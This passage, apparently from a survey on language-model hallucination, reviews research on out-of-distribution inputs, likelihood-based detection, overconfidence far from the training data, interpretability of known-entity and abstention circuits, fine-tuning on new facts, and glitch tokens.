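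Sun and colleagues also searched Olmo-7B's training corpus of about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they computed the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output, and compared that share with how often the trigger reproduced the error in the model. The correlation was 0.72, so the associations behind these errors largely match patterns in the training text, as both Sun and colleagues' account and Hu and colleagues' would predict. Showing that the patterns cause the errors would require adding or removing such documents and retraining the model.

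## What it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution

The errors described so far occurred on fairly ordinary questions. Another explanation for hallucination is that the input was unlike the model's training data. Testing this explanation requires a definition of "unlike", and the usual one is harder to apply than it looks.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The definition is useful only for kinds of input, such as questions in Faroese or photographs taken under water, and a researcher has to choose the kinds. It would cover almost everything if applied to individual inputs, because nearly every fifty-word prompt is unique and the probability of that exact string is tiny.

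One can also compare whole distributions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, say there is no shift when inputs $x$ and answers $y$ have the same joint distribution in training and in use. That distribution is a product,

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

so a shift can change the inputs, the relation between inputs and answers, or both.

### Strange inputs, changed answers and missing answers

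In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Tamang and colleagues imagine a classifier that was trained on pictures of dogs on grass and is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unusual, but the correct label is still "dog".

In a concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami because the correct answer has changed since training. The question itself is still familiar, so it is not an out-of-distribution input, and a filter for unfamiliar inputs would let it through.

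Some inputs have no valid answer. If a classifier that knows only cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, both of its possible outputs are wrong. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both this case and cases where the correct answer has changed, but the remedies differ. New data would fix the answer about Messi, whereas the classifier needs a way to decline to answer the fox picture. A two-class softmax does not provide one, though a language model can at least write that it does not know.

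### Why "outside" is hard to establish

If a classifier was trained on a small public dataset, anyone can look through the images to check whether they include foxes. A large language model's training corpus is harder to check because it contains trillions of tokens and is often secret. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites the size of these corpora as the reason for the shortage of research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs to language models.

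Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model on data they control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter character-level model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. They put typos into new stories and used sparse autoencoders to count the active internal features. With a typo in every word, the count in the sixth layer was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional features as spurious concepts.

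They also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Typos in 5% of the words cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. These inputs are much less clearly out-of-distribution, because the web is full of typos. The typos may also have lowered accuracy partly by destroying information needed to answer the questions, rather than only by making the text unfamiliar.

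Some researchers try to measure how much test inputs overlap with training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, uses photographs in which the object in question is not the main subject or looks unusual. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlaps by no more than 5% with a set of such images. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can measure this overlap.

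Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, instead trained a simple classifier to tell the training set from a new set of inputs. They scored the new set by the average probability the classifier gave to the right source, which ranges from 0.5 if the two sets look the same to 1 if they are easy to separate. As they point out, a new set taken entirely from one narrow part of the training data would also get a high score. For example, a thousand photographs of red cars are easy to tell from a general photo collection, even if they all came from that collection.

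### Hard cases

A question about an obscure but real person is inside the training distribution, because questions of that kind are common even if the particular name is not. The model can still lack the answer, as the birthday bound showed.

A model could assign the same probability to a made-up surname as to a real one it has never seen, so the spelling may not indicate that a person is invented. However, the only valid answer to a question about an invented person is that no such person is known. An experiment with invented names therefore tests rarity and the lack of an answer together, unless it also includes rare names of real people.

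Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may go wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because such a question could be rare in their training text. They offer no data, and the example is doubtful because this is an old riddle that circulates in several versions. A better test would be to ask whether two pounds of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The wording is almost the same as in the original riddle, where the two weigh the same, but now the feathers are heavier. A model that got this wrong would probably have been misled by the question's resemblance to a familiar riddle rather than by its unfamiliarity, much like the models that followed a strong association to the wrong scientist.

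A familiar question in a rare language, such as asking for the capital of Australia in Faroese, is close to a pure covariate shift because the correct answer is the same as in English. Whether the question counts as outside the training distribution is a matter of degree, since web corpora contain some Faroese. A model may have learned the fact from English pages and still fail to retrieve it when asked in Faroese.

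Random pixels are the clearest case, because a program that draws every pixel independently has practically no chance of producing anything like a photograph. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use noise images as inputs that are far from real images by construction. Some prompts about such an image still have a valid answer, such as "Describe this image", while others do not, such as "What breed is this dog?"

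### Why low probability is a poor test

A generative model assigns a likelihood to every input, so an obvious test for inputs outside the training distribution is to flag those with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this test can fail badly. They used Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods. They trained it on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and tested it on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset).

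They report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and the density of a typical house number was roughly $2^{3300}$ times higher. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood (1.833 bits) than new pictures of clothing (2.958).

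Two other types of generative model had the same problem, including PixelCNN, which builds an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model builds text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap partly to how much the pixel values vary in each dataset.

The most probable sequence can still be atypical. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any given sequence with 90 heads. But about 17 trillion sequences have 90 heads and only one has 100, so 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. A test that flags improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads, because no other sequence is more probable.

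*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains the image results similarly. A region can have a very high density but so little volume that its total probability is negligible. This would also explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high likelihood. The paper's test combines the likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data can vary near the input.

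Better training would not necessarily help. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. For example, storing the square of each brightness value instead of the value itself changes the densities and can change which of two images has the higher density, even though the images are the same. This objection does not apply to text, because tokens are discrete and have actual probabilities, but the coin problem still applies.

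In theory, the best test is the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the inputs one wants to catch. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that those inputs are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. For a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, the original pretrained model can stand in for $p_{\text{out}}$, but a general-purpose model has no obvious broader model to be compared with.

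Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Resultant* (2024) lists several, including that some models learn local pixel correlations instead of what the image shows, and calls the fundamental reasons unresolved. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that a failed likelihood test is not clear evidence of a miscalibrated model, because the test itself may be at fault.

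### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that many classifiers are confident in their answers even when an input is unlike their training data. Their theorem covers networks that combine linear layers with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

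Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good. From then on the logits are

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. Unless the two largest entries of $Vx$ are equal, the gap between the top logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose $a$ is zero and $Vx$ is (2, 1, 0), the same logits as for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. The top probability is 0.67 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. It tends to 1 for almost every direction, provided that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. A higher temperature only delays this.

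Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Its assumptions fit language models even less well. Each token's vector comes from a fixed table, so a user can make a prompt longer, which affects attention, but cannot multiply a token's vector by ten. Transformers also use normalisation layers, which rescale each activation vector to a standard size, so multiplying a vector by ten before normalisation barely changes the result.

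Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer-normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training finds the parameters, since Ziomek and colleagues also show that other parameters can fit the data equally well but give unbounded outputs. The proof that confidence must approach 1 therefore does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, but a transformer can still be highly confident when its outputs are bounded. If the top logit leads the second by 10 and the others are much lower, the top option gets a probability of 99.995%.

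Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs were more cautious than the theorem might suggest. Across eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. This constant was close to the best output a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

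Kang and colleagues propose that trained weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. Unusual inputs overlap less with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The same pattern appeared in networks with layer normalisation. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which describes inputs that grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used images of normal size that were, for example, rotated, blurred or drawn as sketches.

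There were exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits pushed the outputs away from the constant, as did noise pixels scattered over photographs of faces. The noise raised a network's age estimates, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

Low confidence also does not guarantee that a model will abstain. In one experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. When an image is unfamiliar, a network that predicts these rewards defaults to −3.5 for each of the ten labels, which is the average score of a random guess, and 0 for abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

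The only text model Kang and colleagues tested classified Amazon reviews, so it is a conjecture that their result extends to models that write answers. If it does, a language model asked about an unfamiliar person would give the usual kind of answer to that question. Asked for a birthday, for example, it would give a date, which would almost certainly be wrong.

### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar outputs

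An output can be unlike the training data even when the input is not. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, are an example. Training adds noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse those steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Without a text prompt, that noise is the only input, and it always comes from the same distribution.

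Aithal, Maini and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample to which the true distribution gives zero or negligible density (*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, 2024). They found that diffusion models produce such samples by blending neighbouring clusters of training data, a process they call mode interpolation.

In the simplest experiment, each "image" is a single number. The 50,000 training numbers came from three equally weighted bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it should never occur. Yet some of the 100 million numbers that the trained model generated fell in the gaps between the curves.

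The cause is an error in the learned score. The score is the slope of the log density, and it sets the direction and strength of each denoising step. When almost no noise is left, the true score jumps from about −200 just below 1.5, a strong push towards 1, to about +200 just above it, a strong push towards 2. The network learned a smooth curve in place of this jump, so its push near the midpoint is too weak and some samples stay in the gap. When Aithal and colleagues generated numbers with the true score instead, none landed in the gap.

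More training data, more denoising steps and greater distance between clusters all made the in-between samples rarer. Moving the third centre from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between it and its neighbour. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters on a grid, in-between samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs had two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands drew some hands with missing or extra fingers. The case for mode interpolation is weaker here, because an image with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel average of two training images. They argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. A two-dimensional map of the activations supports this for the shapes, but for the hands they rely mostly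 on analogy.

Late in the generation process, the model's prediction of the final image kept changing for faulty samples but stabilized for valid ones. A filter based on this difference removed 95% of the faulty shape images and kept 95% of the valid ones. For images of hands, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the valid ones.

These experiments are designed so that any output outside the training distribution is wrong. This does not hold for text, where a correct answer to a new question may be a sentence nobody has written before. False text can also resemble the training data, since a false birthday looks just like thousands of true ones.

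## Unfamiliar names, facts, domains and tokens

Assistant models give made-up answers to some questions about obscure people and decline to answer others, so their networks must contain some imperfect signal of whether the model has learned facts about the person named. Researchers have found parts of this signal in several models.

### How a familiar name can release an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million internal features and used it to chart which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. They tested the chart by changing those features in the original model and observing the output.

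One of the names Lindsey and colleagues tested was Michael Batkin, about whom the model had no information. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant the same thing, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced this refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active on any prompt formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Another group of features, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens them.

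A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

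This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study. Some known-answer features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Recognizing Karpathy's name apparently kept the model from declining, so it gave a plausible answer.

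Lindsey and colleagues examined only a handful of prompts, and their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question. The experiments show that the circuit can produce an invented answer, but they don't measure how many everyday errors come from it.

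A somewhat earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), is more systematic. It tests Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. It counts an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The unknown entities were real, so the questions about them had answers.

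Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on most known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types. The best ones were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown entities also responded to near misses such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". To test whether a feature affects behavior, they added its direction $d$ to the model's activation vector $x$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

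$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate of the smaller Gemma model to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, so this test shows what the direction does when it dominates the computation. Ferrando and colleagues avoided that problem in another test by altering the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction, and the model then refused much less often.

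The directions were found in the base model, before any post-training, yet they also changed how often the chat model refused. Pretraining therefore probably produced the distinction between known and unknown entities, and post-training linked it to refusal. The unknown-entity direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Some of the affected attention heads (the parallel attention operations in a layer) normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, so the signal that leads to a refusal also seems to hinder recall.

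### When the signal to abstain is too weak

A model may detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that settle the matter in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They compared the highest logit among a set $A$ of tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", with the highest logit among all other tokens, $C$:

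$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The questions came from three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, and others come with documents that don't contain the answer. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. Still, every model had a positive margin on some unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

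To find the parts of the model responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to every attention head and to the feed-forward network in every layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once while pushing all the gates open and once while pushing them shut. The parts whose gates resisted the push make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that favor answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the margin.

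With the abstention parts strengthened by a factor of up to three, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but they also declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. The change made the models more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Even at a factor of 1,000, they still answered some unanswerable questions, whereas strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable ones.

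A small classifier that used the activity of each of the circuit's parts separately was more accurate than the margin (81.4% compared with 69.2%), mostly because needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, as the published rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer fell only from about 30% to 25%.

Nguyen and colleagues find that the push to answer comes first, while Lindsey and colleagues describe refusal as the default. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Claude also had a pathway that favored naming a sport on the Batkin question, though another pathway outweighed it. The two studies also used different models and questions, and a passage that lacks the answer need not contain an unfamiliar name. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as the birthday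 of an obscure person. Ferrando and colleagues offer some evidence on those. Among the questions that a small Gemma chat model answered, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where chance is 0.5.

### Answers that imitate the training labels

Post-training connects the signal of unfamiliarity to a response, so the examples it uses should affect what that response is. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Kang had earlier found that image classifiers drift towards a constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. The 2024 paper proposed that language models also have a default response, but that it comes from the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data.

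The reasoning is that the pretrained network offers little help in connecting an unfamiliar question to its answer. Training can still reduce the loss on such examples by finding one distribution of answers that does as well as possible on all of them, whatever the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. If the examples have ordinary labels, the best blind guess is the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar examples.

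Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by testing the pretrained model on each question, then fine-tuned copies of it on different versions of the data. In one version of the MMLU exam data, the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new, unfamiliar questions, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both copies favored the right letter.

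One experiment tested abstention with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A copy of the model trained on the true answer to every training question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, abstained on more of them instead. A third copy saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions had no relation to familiarity. Expressions of doubt in the training data therefore have to be attached to the questions that the particular model cannot answer.

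Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain on them. This is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, because the experimenters changed the reward and retrained the model.

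Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training, and in longer texts its scores can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. If the unfamiliar examples it was trained on mostly had high scores, it gives high scores to claims it cannot verify, including invented ones. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on texts sampled from the same pretrained model it was built from. The statements about unfamiliar subjects in those texts were mostly false and got low scores.

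| Training method | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious version produced about as many true statements as the standard one and far fewer false ones. These results come from one older model, fine-tuned for one task at a time. The theory also covers only wholly unfamiliar subjects, not partly familiar ones such as Karpathy's publications.

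### New facts that damage old ones

Unfamiliar material in fine-tuning can also cause errors on familiar questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They sorted questions such as "Where is Paris located?" by how well the model knew the answer before fine-tuning. For each question they used ten different prompts, with one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. A fact was "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only in the random samples, and "unknown" if no answer was ever right.

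They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of these facts. The table shows the model's accuracy on highly known facts absent from the fine-tuning data, both when general accuracy peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
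| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and the damage appeared only as it learned them. A regression over all the mixtures and stages of training summarises the relationship:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce from a fine-tuning set of size $|D|$, and accuracy is a percentage over all test questions. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar equation holds, with smaller effects, for types of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

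The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% required a dataset of only unknown facts and far more training than the model needed. With the natural mixture, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell by only 2.5 points even after 50 passes. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

Relabelling the unknown examples as "I don't know" also reduced errors. When half of the training data was unknown, the model at its peak answered every question and got 43% right. With relabelling, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% right and 22% wrong overall. It therefore gave somewhat fewer right answers but less than half as many wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with further training.

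Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later experiments on others reproduced the effect. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and checked key results on other models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study, and first trained the model on the facts about some of them. In the fine-tuning data, they replaced all the facts of one type, such as the university, with facts about people the model had not been trained on. Accuracy on the facts of that type that the model had already learned fell by more than half after three passes through the data, a normal length for fine-tuning.

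The damage was much smaller if some known facts of the same type remained in the data. A small set of entirely new facts could therefore do more harm than a larger set that mixed new and known facts. Dang and colleagues also found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name, and that accuracy fell with it. This resembles the effect of Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity direction. Adding a few known facts near the end of training largely restored both attention and accuracy.

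### Why learning new facts causes errors

Fine-tuning on unknown facts may encourage hallucination because it rewards the model for giving answers that its stored knowledge does not support, and the model might learn to do the same elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that the network runs out of capacity to store facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for a third, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar names.

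They first repeated the original experiment on small Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They then taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names combined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million new facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas the identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale tested. If the model had simply run out of capacity, the losses would have been similar in both cases.

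Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate names, made by replacing one or two tokens with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) to measure how closely the model's internal vectors for each kind of name resembled its vectors for real cities. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were larger for the kinds of names that were more similar to real cities.

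| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains the order. Suppose the network represents each place by a vector $k$ and each country by a vector $u$, and that it computes a country's logit from both. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a new place $j$ with country $a$ then changes the logit of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

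$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where angle brackets denote dot products and $\bar u$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the vectors for the two names are similar. If the vectors were perpendicular, Milan would be unaffected. Kaplan and colleagues treat this as a qualitative account that predicts which names do more damage, but not how much.

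The result is evidence against a purely behavioral explanation, since training rewarded the same unsupported answers for both kinds of name. That explanation could still be right, because a model might learn to guess only when a name looks like an identifier. The result also does not conflict with the findings on abstention by Kang and colleagues, who measured what a model does when it lacks a fact, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts it had.

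Much of the damage is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, which cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones. On Alpaca, a realistic set of instructions and replies, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 with the penalty. Developers can also choose examples that match what a model has already learned, as the makers of Llama 3 did, according to Gekhman and colleagues. Fine-tuning on new facts has thus been shown to cause errors in small and medium-sized models, but it is probably a modest cause where developers take such precautions.

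### Translation outside the training domain

Machine translation provided an early controlled test of how models handle unfamiliar subject matter. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English transformer on 1.1 million sentence pairs from medical texts. They tested it on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar domains: software documentation, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Given one German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it", the system produced a fluent statement about how a drug behaves in patients with kidney impairment.

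For comparison, they trained an older, statistical system on the same data. It builds a translation from stored phrase pairs and tracks which parts of the source it has covered. Outside medicine, the two systems had similarly low BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One author then judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if its content was inadequate but its English was at least partly fluent.

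| System | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, medical | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 61.5 | 11.7 | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical | 58.4 | 11.8 | 1% | 4% |

When Müller and colleagues trained the neural system on all five domains, its average score on the four previously unfamiliar ones rose from 11.7 to 35.4, so the difficulty of the texts alone did not explain the low scores. Subtitles and the Koran still stayed below 20. The software texts contained slightly more unknown words than the subtitles but scored much higher, so unknown words were only part of the problem.

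The comparison also shows that a change of domain does not by itself produce fluent inventions, since the statistical system failed too but mostly produced broken English. A neural translator is in effect a language model of English with the source sentence as an additional input. If the network represents an unfamiliar sentence poorly, its output need not depend on that sentence, and it can simply generate medical prose. Kang and colleagues later found similar default behavior in question answering.

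The rates come from a single annotator, but *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports similar ones, 33–35% outside the training domain and 1–2% inside it. It links part of the problem to errors that build on a system's own earlier output. The systems in both papers were trained on far narrower data than today's general-purpose models, whose training data includes laws and subtitles as well as medical texts. The rates therefore don't show how well current models translate, though a rare language or a specialised subject could still create a similar gap.

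### Tokens that training left out

A rare surname usually consists of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar combination. Occasionally, a token itself is unfamiliar, because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A username that appears thousands of times in the vocabulary data can become a single token. If the developers then leave the pages containing it out of the training corpus, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model never learns to use it. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", although the second is hardly ever needed once the first exists.

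Such entries are known as glitch tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) detect them from the model's weights. Each token has an input vector, which training adjusts to suit the text only when the token appears. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks all the vectors a little at each step, so the vector of an absent token ends up close to zero or stays near its small starting value. Tokens with short input vectors are therefore likely glitch tokens. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, Land and Bartolo measure how close a token's vector is to the average vector of tokens known to be unused.

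They then check the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. An ordinary token gets a high probability in such a prompt, so they count a candidate as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. OLMo's training corpus is public, so they could compare the method with actual training counts for that model, and the two agreed closely. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

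The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a leading space, which is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse this vocabulary but were trained on different data. They did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself. The larger GPT-2 model they tested had 67 confirmed glitch tokens and GPT-J had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from its own training dataset, had only 10. The main cause seems to be a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model, rather than anything odd about the strings.

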